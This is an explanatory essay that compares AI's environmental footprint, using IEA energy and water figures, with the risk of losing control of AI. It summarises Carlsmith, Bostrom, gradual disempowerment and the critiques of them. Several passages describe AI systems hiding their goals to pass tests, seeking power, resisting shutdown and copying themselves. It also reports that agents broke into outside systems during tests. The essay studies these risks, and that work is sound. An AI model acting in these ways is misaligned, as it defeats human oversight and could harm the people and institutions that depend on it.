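# Whether environmental harm or loss of control is the more pressing catastrophic threat from AI

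## The two threats and what ranking them means

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do very large-scale harm in more than one way. One worry is environmental damage from the data centres that companies are rapidly building to run AI, which use electricity, water, land and minerals. The other is that people will lose control of very capable AI systems, with consequences that could include human extinction. Governments, charities and researchers have limited money and attention, so people argue over which danger is more pressing. Much of that argument goes wrong early because "more pressing" has several meanings and the two threats are loosely defined.

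### Loss of control and misalignment

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) access to its cloud servers and a target for cutting costs. The agent meets the target in a way nobody wanted. Staff try to switch it off and discover that it has copied itself to machines they can't trace. This could happen without the agent being conscious or malicious.

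A chatbot that gives a wrong answer acts against its user's intentions, but it doesn't meet the full definition of loss of control because the user can close the window.

Specialists haven't settled on one definition of loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, found that the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily imply that the loss is permanent. They propose sorting cases by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The lowest category on their scale is "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people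 can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Anyone who ranks the threats has to choose a point on that scale. If they count deviations, they will find many cases, most of them mild, but if they count only the strict kind, they will never have a case to cite because nobody would be left to record one.

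Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which during training had earned the same reward as collecting the coin. Misalignment can also come from the goal a developer sets. If the developer rewards something easy to score, such as answers that convince a human judge, the system can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

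Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish misalignment from loss of control. A system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay under their control, but a misaligned system may too, if the safety measures around it are good enough. Misalignment is therefore one possible cause of losing control. Stix and colleagues add another, malfunction, which could still happen even if alignment were solved.

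Specialists also describe a slower version, called passive loss of control. People hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, the decisions grow too complex or opaque to check, and oversight stops working in practice, even though no system resists it. Bengio and colleagues and Uuk and colleagues both concentrate on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. Most of the dispute over priorities is also about the active kind.

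### Catastrophic and existential

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm from which humanity can recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss can happen even if people survive, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever remove.

Writers draw the lower boundary of catastrophe in different places. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, calls a risk catastrophic once it affects roughly 10% of the world's population. The definition doesn't require that many deaths. One of the chapter's historical examples is the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of those then alive. The chapter also lists mass unemployment and the surveillance of hundreds of millions of people as possible catastrophes, though neither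 would have to kill anyone. Ecological damage could therefore qualify as catastrophic under this definition without coming close to causing extinction.

Loss of control covers a range of outcomes, not all of them existential. The bounded kind in Stix and colleagues' scale would be a catastrophe at worst. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, while others think such outcomes implausible. A writer who compares "AI extinction" with "AI's water use" is therefore comparing the worst outcome of losing control with an ordinary environmental harm.

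### Why AI has a physical footprint

Software runs on physical machines. Developers train a model by running vast numbers of calculations over large amounts of data and gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers. Everyday use, which engineers call inference, also takes computation, because chips have to process every question to a chatbot. Developers have lately improved their models partly by letting them compute for longer before they answer, which shifts more of the computation from training to use.

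Most of this happens on specialised chips in data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Energy demand from AI* that servers, the computers themselves, use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average. Storage uses about 5% and networking up to 5%. The chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and cooling them takes about 7% of the electricity in the efficient giant centres that large cloud companies run, and over 30% in less efficient ones that serve a single firm. Batteries and backup generators stand by for power cuts.

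Cooling matters so much because the newest equipment is so dense. By 2027, a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. By the IEA's figures, a traditional data centre uses 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large one for AI can use more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 households.

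AI's environmental footprint is the energy, water, land and minerals that its hardware and data centres use, and the emissions and waste they produce. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), includes the supply chain from critical minerals to discarded electronics, in a passage that The Maritime Executive quotes.

AI can harm the environment even when everything works as its owners intended. For example, an American developer facing a long wait for a grid connection may build a gas-fired power plant beside the data centre. The IEA has tracked such projects by satellite and found that about a fifth have begun clearing land or building. Each plant emits carbon dioxide for as long as it burns gas. The data centre's cooling system may also draw on local water, the site takes up land, and the servers eventually become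 waste.

The IEA estimates that energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. But many more people now use AI, and newer uses such as video generation or agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text reply. Some of AI's growth may be what economists call a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use, which cancels part or all of the savings. Some of the growth would have happened anyway.

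Systemic environmental risk is the risk of large-scale ecological harm from how AI changes economies and ecosystems, beyond its own footprint. If AI makes economies grow faster, for instance, people will buy and build more. The IEA's modelling suggests that this extra growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4%. Energy measured at data centres would not include any of this increase. Data centre figures are also a flawed estimate of AI's footprint because they usually include email, film streaming and everything else that runs there.

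### Four meanings of "more pressing"

A person who calls one threat more pressing than the other may be answering any of these questions:

1. Severity: which harm is larger if it happens?
2. Probability: which harm is more likely to happen?
3. Timing: which harm comes sooner?
4. Marginal effort: where does the next unit of effort do the most good?

The answers can differ without contradiction. Someone may think that loss of control would be the worse disaster and that ecological damage is more certain and will come sooner, yet have no view on where the next million dollars should go.

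Severity and probability combine naturally. Bengio and colleagues define risk as a combination of the two, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. That gives the expected harm:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{probability} \times \text{severity}$$

For a threat with several possible outcomes, one multiplies for each outcome and adds up the results:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i \, S_i$$

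where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, $S_i$ is its severity, and the outcomes don't overlap. The longer form suits this subject better. It makes little sense to ask whether AI will have an environmental footprint, because it has one already; the uncertainty is over how large the damage will become. With loss of control there is uncertainty about whether it will happen at all and also about how bad it would be.

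Ranking the threats by probability times severity requires a common unit for severity, which the formula does not provide. Measuring severity in deaths, money, extinct species or generations never born can produce different rankings, and choosing among these units is a moral judgement. The probabilities also need a time period, since the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 may be very different from the probability that it ever happens.

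"More pressing" can also refer either to when the damage will arrive or to when the last good chance to prevent it will pass. The second date may come long before the first, so a distant harm can call for work now. The IEA notes that a data centre can be running two or three years after planning starts, while power systems take longer to plan and build. Decisions about a data centre's energy supply therefore come early. Bengio and colleagues write that managing the risk of loss of control could take substantial preparation, even though its timing is unclear.

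Marginal effort is the question that a funder or a minister actually faces, and it depends on two more terms. Tractability is how much of a risk a given amount of extra effort would remove. Neglectedness is how little effort a risk already receives. In the simplest version:

$$\text{harm averted by extra effort} = \text{expected harm} \times \text{share of the risk that the effort removes}$$

A smaller risk can rank above a huge one if an inexpensive remedy for the smaller risk is already available and nobody knows how to reduce the huge one. Neglectedness is deliberately left out of the formula. It matters mainly because early effort tends to find the easy gains, so a neglected risk is often more tractable at the margin. Multiplying by both tractability and neglectedness may therefore count the same advantage twice.

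### How the dispute took shape in 2023

The comparison with climate change reached a wide public in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped lay the foundations of modern AI, gave an interview to Reuters. He had just left Google's parent company, Alphabet, so that he could speak freely about the technology's risks. In the interview, on 5 May, he said he would not like to "devalue" climate change, which was "a huge risk too", but said of AI, "I think this might end up being more urgent" (Coulter, 2023). He explained that the advice on climate change is easy, because people just have to stop burning carbon, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

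Three days later, Daniel (2023) reported the comparison in *Fortune* under the headline *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat than climate change*, which refers to size rather than urgency. In the words Coulter quotes, Hinton said that the AI threat was more urgent and that its remedy was unknown, but he made no claim about size. The lack of a known remedy is a reason to put additional money into research on AI risk, but it is also a reason to expect more from additional money spent on a threat whose remedy is known.

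Hinton was also comparing AI with climate change as a whole, most of which is not caused by AI. The IEA projects that even in 2035, data centres of all kinds will cause only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. Asking whether loss of control outranks climate change is therefore different from asking whether it outranks AI's own environmental damage, and the two questions need different evidence.

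On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement on AI risk. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. They held that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". The statement doesn't mention climate change, although climate scientists were among those who signed. Pandemics and nuclear war are given only as examples, so the wording doesn't exclude climate change, and "alongside" doesn't rank the risks. The statement also doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so a signatory might have had in mind loss of control, or people using AI to make weapons.

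Critics called this a distraction from harm that AI was already doing, such as bias, which TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement* mentions. Others have not chosen between the concerns. The physicist Johan Hansson's *Is our embrace of AI naïve and could it lead to an environmental disaster?* treats both the extinction statement and AI's demand for electricity as reasons for alarm.

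### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. Theory can describe how either threat would cause harm and how bad the harm could get. Physical measurements and projections give figures for electricity, emissions and water, which are more certain for last year than for 2035. Tests and incidents show what AI systems have done, and researchers have to infer from these what more capable systems might do. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 such studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that this grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Several of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

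Expert surveys provide probabilities, but these are opinions. Studies of public attention test whether concern for one risk displaces concern for the other, and laws and policies help show where governments already direct their effort. Some object that nobody should rank the two threats at all.

The evidence for the two threats is also uneven, which affects any ranking. Engineers can measure a data centre's resource use, while researchers have to study the severe forms of loss of control before they happen. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with tight budgets not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to take resources for it from risks with firmer evidence. They warn that loss of control may look less well supported than simpler risks even where the danger is comparable, and that a uniform standard of proof is therefore not neutral.

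## Arguments that loss of control is the greater threat

People who put loss of control first usually rely on an argument about AI systems more capable than any that exist today. Its standard form has five premises:

1. Developers will probably build AI systems that are more capable than people.
2. It is hard to specify what goals such a system should have, and hard to verify what goals it has ended up with.
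3. Most goals give a capable system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. A capable enough system could succeed at this even if people tried to stop it.
5. People could not undo the result.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the argument's vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith broke the argument into steps that readers can accept or reject separately. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), two veteran AI safety researchers, Yudkowsky and Soares, drew the bleakest conclusion, that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

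### Capable systems with the wrong goals

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking or political persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is good enough to predict what would happen if the system gained power over people, or if somebody tried to switch it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but lacks the third property because it models only the game.

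One reason to expect systems that outthink people is that machines don't share the human brain's limits. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer's clock runs some ten million times faster, a comparison Carlsmith takes from Bostrom. Speed alone doesn't make a machine intelligent, so this doesn't prove that machines will outthink people, but it does make human ability look like an arbitrary place for progress to stop.

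Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that developers won't bother to build planners. A company could automate its chief executive's strategy work with separate narrow tools that forecast earnings, draft plans, and predict whether a panel of judges would find a plan legal and ethical. He replies that the tools together would still form a planner. He also wrote that he would be substantially comforted if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful. Companies now sell AI agents, so this possibility is less reassuring than it was in 2021.

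The second premise rests on how developers train these systems, often by rewarding an easily scored proxy for what they want. In one case Carlsmith describes, developers wanted a system to finish a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

A perfect measure of success wouldn't remove the difficulty, because training selects for behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The agent described earlier that ignored the moved coin is an example. On a larger scale, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use birth control. Carlsmith also mentions a simulation in which trees hid the agents from predators. The agents evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them.

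Verification is also hard for a reason that few other technologies share. A system whose goals differ from its trainers' may be better able to pursue those goals if it passes their tests. The computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered a crude version of this problem when he tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. His program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to replicate fast only some of the time, so some of them passed.

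Those organisms did not know that Ofria existed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which follows Carlsmith's premises closely, lists "situational awareness" as a precondition for the danger, meaning that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could pass tests deliberately. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for good behaviour that lasts only until a system is strong enough to drop it.

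### Why almost any goal rewards power

An instrumental goal is one pursued because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom, building on earlier work by Steve Omohundro, listed several that would serve almost any final goal. Even without a survival instinct, a system has reason to preserve itself, because it can keep pursuing its goal if it still exists. It also has reason to prevent changes to that goal, since a system with a new goal would stop working on the old one. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would also help it achieve its goal.

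Suppose developers put a system in charge of an electricity grid that serves two towns, and a flaw in its goal makes it send power only to the first town during storms. People in the second town may suffer badly, but Carlsmith doesn't count this as a threat to humanity, because engineers can notice the fault and take the system offline. The case changes if the system also hacks into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resists the engineers, which he calls power-seeking. In his version of the third premise, if a strategically aware system plans towards a flawed goal, we should expect by default that in some circumstances it will seek power in ways its designers didn't intend.

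AI agents can learn to seek control because it helps them reach another goal. In a small experiment, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place because the team that controlled them tended to win. The designers weren't trying to discourage this, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to train agents not to do it.

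Carlsmith answers the objection that plenty of intelligent people show no interest in domination by arguing that they face poor odds and have scruples. Hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The incentive is always there, and behaviour depends on how easily one can act on it.

Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in that answer. Instrumental convergence, the usual name for the third premise, is a prediction about real systems and doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence. Developers might be able to train systems that never consider plans to seize power, even where such plans would work. Carlsmith thinks this would be "a delicate dance", but he also says this part of the argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

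### Winning, and whether people could recover

Carlsmith concludes that an AI system that seeks power is far from certain to get it. He says it might copy itself to other computers, steal or earn money, hire or deceive people, take over automated factories, or design a virus. But he points out that a chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide, that defenders will have AI systems of their own, and that a rogue system might face rival rogue systems. He adds that beating a large, well-equipped organisation is much harder than beating the best individual human at a task.

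The fifth premise depends on the difference between an accident and an opponent. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a strategic system would also work against the people trying to stop it, and would become harder to stop as it gained power. Engineers made aircraft safe over decades by learning from many crashes. Carlsmith compares a capable, misaligned system to an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone, in which case people may have no chance to learn from the first escape.

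### Where the three texts differ

Bostrom gave much of his attention to a single superintelligence, a system far better than people in almost every field, that comes to dominate the world. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a single system, superiority in almost every field, or a sudden leap in AI abilities. He argues that many misaligned systems competing with each other could leave humans just as powerless, much as chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run even though no one person rules it.

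The larger difference is in confidence. Carlsmith has six premises, since he treats the incentive to build these systems and the badness of the outcome as separate steps, and he multiplies their probabilities:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \prod_{k=1}^{6} P(\text{premise}_k \mid \text{premises } 1 \text{ to } k-1)$$

If each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all of them happening would be about 26%. Carlsmith's own rough estimate was about 5% by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022.

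Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. This claim is conditional, so it doesn't depend on Carlsmith's first two premises. To be 95% sure of it, one would need to give the other four an average probability of almost 99%. A reviewer for Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that they haven't settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would actually defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first two correspond to steps where Carlsmith is unsure. However, Carlsmith warns that people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the product.

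### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could end up powerless even if every AI system did what its owner asked. This would be the end point of the passive loss of control described earlier.

One argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they can't run without people. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. The need for human work gives people a form of control alongside votes, strikes and boycotts, but it is easier to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

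Kulveit and colleagues then argue that as AI replaces that work, firms that keep humans in charge of their decisions will lose to faster competitors that don't. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and governments would come to rely on taxes from AI profits. They would then resemble states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Automated police and surveillance would make protest easier to contain, and the firms that profit from AI could spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

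Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government income for everybody would shift the problem rather than solve it. People would keep their purchasing power, but they would depend on a state that no longer relied on them.

For a long time this could look like prosperity. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but control less and less of what happens. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to unmet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues also quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who expects that an automated industrial economy could kill people off through pollution and resource depletion as well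 as war. In that case the two threats would no longer be separate, because the loss of control would cause the environmental harm that kills people.

The evidence for gradual loss of control is historical analogy and economic reasoning. The scenario requires AI to replace nearly all human work, including the work of soldiers and officials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while some essential work still required people, they would keep their leverage. The scenario's advantage over the standard argument is that it doesn't depend on the disputed third premise. It starts from competition between firms and governments, which already exists, and doesn't require predicting the inner workings of a future machine.

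### From a real risk to the first priority

The arguments so far suggest that loss of control is a real risk, but they don't rank it against environmental harm. Carlsmith states that he doesn't discuss how work on this risk compares with work on other problems. Ranking it first requires further claims about permanence, scale and time.

One argument is that loss of control could be permanent. After a disaster they survive, people can rebuild a flooded city on higher ground and pass better laws. If they lose control for good, they can't use what they have learned. An irreversible mistake therefore deserves more caution than a recoverable one of similar size. This is a good argument, but it applies only to some losses of control, because only "strict" loss of control is permanent on Stix and colleagues' scale. Some ecological harm, such as the extinction of a species, is permanent too.

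The claim about scale compares threats by expected harm. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million expected deaths. A harm that was certain to happen would have to kill eight million people to match it. Many writers also count the people who would never be born, which makes the severity so large that even a tiny probability of extinction can outweigh everything else.

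Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues criticize that last move in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The essay, by three Montreal academics and a Google vice-president, was written for the magazine *Noema* after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. They compare the move to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation gives the same answer however weak the evidence is. They note that an asteroid could wipe out humanity, but we spend little on deflecting asteroids because the chance is low.

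The objection works against anyone who relies on infinite or astronomical stakes, but it is much weaker against someone who counts only people now alive and thinks the chance is one in a thousand. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths, and loss of control becomes a much lower priority. The argument from scale therefore needs a probability. Richards and colleagues call extinction by rogue AI "extremely unlikely", but they don't give a number either.

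Some argue that loss of control is more pressing because the chance to prevent it may close soon. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, according to Penguin's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith argues more modestly that the faster AI improves, the less time people have to learn from early failures and respond to them. If control is lost slowly, people may have decades to act, which weakens the case for urgency, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would notice the problem only after losing the means to fix it.

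Even if the threat is urgent, extra effort might also not reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning individual AI systems wouldn't be enough.

### Superintelligence as an environmental risk

In *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that a superintelligence could destroy the whole biosphere along with humanity, and that it is therefore fundamentally an environmental risk. This is an answer to anyone who objects that the arguments above treat human beings as the only thing worth saving. Torres wanted a protest movement against superintelligence modeled on the climate activist group Extinction Rebellion.

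This argument uses the same premises but has a different victim. A superintelligence told to bring about world peace might destroy all life with nuclear weapons, since nobody would then be left to fight. Asked to prove a mathematical theorem, it might turn the planet into a giant computer, which would be an extreme case of a data centre's footprint. People could add restrictions, but Torres thinks they would always miss one. They also couldn't count on shutting the system down, because if it thought a million times faster than a person, it could do about two years of human thinking in one minute.

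The examples are dated because they depend on a machine that takes instructions absurdly literally, and Carlsmith had already argued that this isn't the main problem. A very capable system would probably understand what people meant by "world peace", and the difficulty would be making it care. Torres's conclusion could still hold, because a system that understood people perfectly but had some other goal might still want the land and the energy.

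A bigger weakness is that losing control needn't destroy the biosphere. Carlsmith's systems might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services. Even if people died out, many other species could do well without them. Torres therefore needs an extra premise, that the system would use up or wreck the natural world, and this premise is less secure than the other five. If it is true, someone who measures severity by species lost has as much reason to fear loss of control as someone who measures it by human lives lost. Torres asks governments to take the threat seriously "alongside climate change" and suggests only that it might be larger.

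### The checkpoints in the *Noema* essay

Richards and colleagues offer the most specific challenge to the five premises. They accept the first for the sake of argument, but note that many AI researchers doubt superintelligence is possible and that AI at the time was easily fooled. They hardly dispute the second, and even support research on detecting manipulative behaviour that can emerge without engineers intending it.

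Some people argue that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, but Richards and colleagues reply that biology shows no such rule. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants is thought to have changed the atmosphere and helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. Carlsmith also finds the analogy between species and AI weak, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

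Their more important argument is that AI systems need people to mine metals, build power stations, make chips and lay cables. A superintelligence would presumably know this and keep humanity alive, much as people have reason to keep the plants that produce their oxygen. But an AI could need people's labour without needing their consent. Carlsmith's list of ways to obtain human labour includes payment, persuasion and blackmail. The AI would also lose this reason to keep people alive once machines could do the work.

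Against the fourth premise, they name checkpoints that AI would have to pass before it could cause extinction, each of which gives people a chance to step in:

- **Automation of the physical economy.** Machines would have to run the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories, before humans became unnecessary. Richards and colleagues thought this far off, because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software.
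- **Weapons.** AI would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments can refuse to give it.
- **Energy and infrastructure.** AI's footprint can grow only if people let it, since "data centers do not build themselves".
- **Manipulation.** AI might persuade people to build or launch things on its behalf. Richards and colleagues would meet this danger by fighting the scams and false information that already exist.

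The first of these has held up best. People still dig the mines, build the chip factories and repair the power lines, and an AI system that killed them would soon stop running. This is a strong reason to doubt sudden extinction in the near future, but a weaker reason to doubt loss of control, which could come well before extinction. AI's dependence on people also gives little protection against gradual disempowerment, in which firms would automate the supply chain themselves because it was profitable.

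The infrastructure checkpoint looks weaker after 2025 and 2026. People still decide whether to build data centres, as Richards and colleagues said, but companies have been choosing to build them very fast. The on-site gas plants that the IEA tracked are one sign of the hurry. The checkpoint offers no protection if everyone who makes that decision has a reason to build. Richards and colleagues also said that AI doesn't compete with humans for resources, but data centres now compete with other users for electricity and water. The competitors are companies rather than rogue machines, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' account better than Bostrom's.

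The manipulation checkpoint has changed because a system that can break into computers doesn't have to persuade anyone to give it access. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Governments make decisions about weapons largely in secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how close the weapons checkpoint is. Carlsmith's virus example also suggests that a system with enough biological skill might bypass that checkpoint, since it might not need access to a government's arsenal.

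All four checkpoints assume that people will recognise the warning signs and act while they still can, an assumption that bears on the fifth premise. Carlsmith calls such signs "warning shots" and hopes for early ones, but he gives reasons not to rely on them. Developers may fix the behaviour they saw without fixing the goal behind it. For example, a system punished for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people catch. More capable systems will make fewer visible mistakes, whether or not they are better aligned. Some developers will continue despite the warnings, for profit or because they fear a rival.

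Carlsmith's example of an ignored warning is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were paying attention by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions kept rising. Carlsmith notes that the comparison is inexact because an AI disaster could be more sudden and easier to trace to its cause, which might provoke a faster response. Still, people have missed so many chances to cut carbon emissions that it is odd to hope they will use every chance to prevent an AI disaster.

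### What the argument can establish without data

This kind of argument can rule out some bad reasons for dismissing the risk. The objections that machines can't be evil or aren't conscious don't challenge any of the five premises. The argument can also show that a danger is possible and identify where people disagree. For example, Carlsmith disagrees with Richards and colleagues much less about whether an AI's goals can go wrong than about whether people would catch the problem in time.

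This argument can't show how likely the danger is. "Hard to specify", "most goals" and "capable enough" are not quantified, and each could be true in a mild sense that leaves people safe. Steps that each look reasonable can also lead to a false conclusion. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, for *The Guardian*, points out that history is full of failed predictions of catastrophe, and that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He fairly adds that someone with a poor record may still be right.

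The argument is also hard to test. Misbehaviour by a system supports the second premise, but the argument also allows for good behaviour, since the system may be aligned or may be hiding its goals until it is stronger. One of the critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* is titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The charge of unfalsifiability is fair against anyone who treats good behaviour as proof of deceit.

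This criticism is less fair when applied to each premise separately. Researchers can look for systems that behave differently when they detect a test or that acquire resources they weren't given, and they can try to infer a system's goals from its internal workings. Many negative results from good methods should lower anyone's estimate of the risk. The fourth premise is the exception, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat a determined human effort to stop it.

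## Arguments that ecological damage is the greater threat

The case for putting ecological damage first starts from harm that people can already observe, so it doesn't depend on predictions about machines nobody has built. Put together from several writers, it has five steps:

1. AI is already damaging the environment.
2. This happens even when AI works exactly as intended.
3. The damage falls on a planet that is already close to dangerous limits, or past them.
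4. Every expansion of AI adds to it.
5. It therefore deserves priority over a danger that may never arrive.

Few writers defend all five. The New Republic's early 2024 essay *The Scariest Part About Artificial Intelligence* has the strongest wording, claiming that AI puts the planet and its people "under existential threat". But the essay compares that threat with worries about writers' jobs, students' papers and the value of human creativity, and doesn't discuss loss of control. *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think* (Luccioni, 2023), a TED talk by a researcher who studies AI's effects on society, does make the comparison. It urges people to talk about AI's current harms "instead of focusing on some future existential risks".

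### Harm that researchers can measure

Luccioni argues that training a model emits carbon today, in amounts researchers can estimate, whereas nobody knows what will happen in 10 or 20 years. She led a study of one language model's emissions and helped create CodeCarbon, a tool that runs alongside training code and estimates its energy use and emissions. Developers can use those estimates to choose a smaller model or cleaner power. Her talk also covers copyright and bias, so environmental damage is only one of the present harms she puts ahead of extinction.

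This is good as an argument about marginal effort. If people can measure a harm and already know how to reduce it, extra work on it will probably achieve something, but nobody can promise that about work on superintelligence.

The argument is weaker on severity, because certainty that a harm exists is little evidence of its size. A small chance of a far larger harm can outweigh a certain one. Not knowing what will happen in the next 20 years is also no reason to treat a danger as impossible. Since Luccioni spoke, AI agents have broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, so at least the milder forms of loss of control are no longer hypothetical.

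Luccioni treats the two concerns as partly compatible. She hopes that better measurement and more openness now will make future models more trustworthy and sustainable, and "maybe less likely to kill us, if that's what you're into".

### Harm from AI that works

Pham Phan Long states the second step most clearly in an October 2026 essay for *Asia Sentinel*. He starts from three risks that Geoffrey Hinton described to CNN: bad actors abusing AI, developers neglecting tests and safeguards, and AI itself going rogue. Pham adds a "fourth dimension", the cumulative demand for energy, water, land, materials and infrastructure. This demand can do harm even if nobody misuses AI, no developer is careless and no system goes rogue.

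Alignment research can't remove the risk of ecological damage, because a perfectly obedient model needs as much electricity as an equally large and heavily used disobedient one. If researchers solved alignment, companies might well build data centres faster, because customers would trust AI with more work.

The argument shows that the environmental problem needs its own remedy, but not that it is the bigger problem, and Pham doesn't claim that it is. He takes the recent incidents with AI agents seriously and wants people to see AI's risks "more completely". Harm without malfunction also isn't unique to the environment, because the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if all AI systems did what their owners asked.

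Harm from machines that work as intended also has a reassuring side, because a data centre has no goals to hide and doesn't resist being switched off. Carlsmith's argument that a loss of control would be permanent rests largely on AI systems that would hide their goals and resist shutdown. With data centres, the companies that profit from building them and the governments that want the investment resist limits. Their resistance may be enough to prevent action, as the history of fossil fuels suggests, but people know how to oppose such interests and have sometimes succeeded.

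### A planet near its limits

More than 100 civil-society groups based a joint statement for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris on the third and fourth steps. The statement, the Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, demands that AI stay compatible with "planetary boundaries". A group of scientists first proposed these limits in 2009 for the processes that keep the Earth stable, including the climate, the water cycle and the variety of living things. Crossing a boundary means leaving the range in which the scientists consider the risk low, though collapse won't necessarily follow.

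Humanity has already crossed several. The groups behind the statement add that 2024 was more than 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, and Pham cites the World Meteorological Organization's finding that 2015 to 2025 were the eleven warmest years on record. The groups conclude that governments must limit AI infrastructure if it can't grow sustainably, and that schools, hospitals and households should get energy first when it is scarce.

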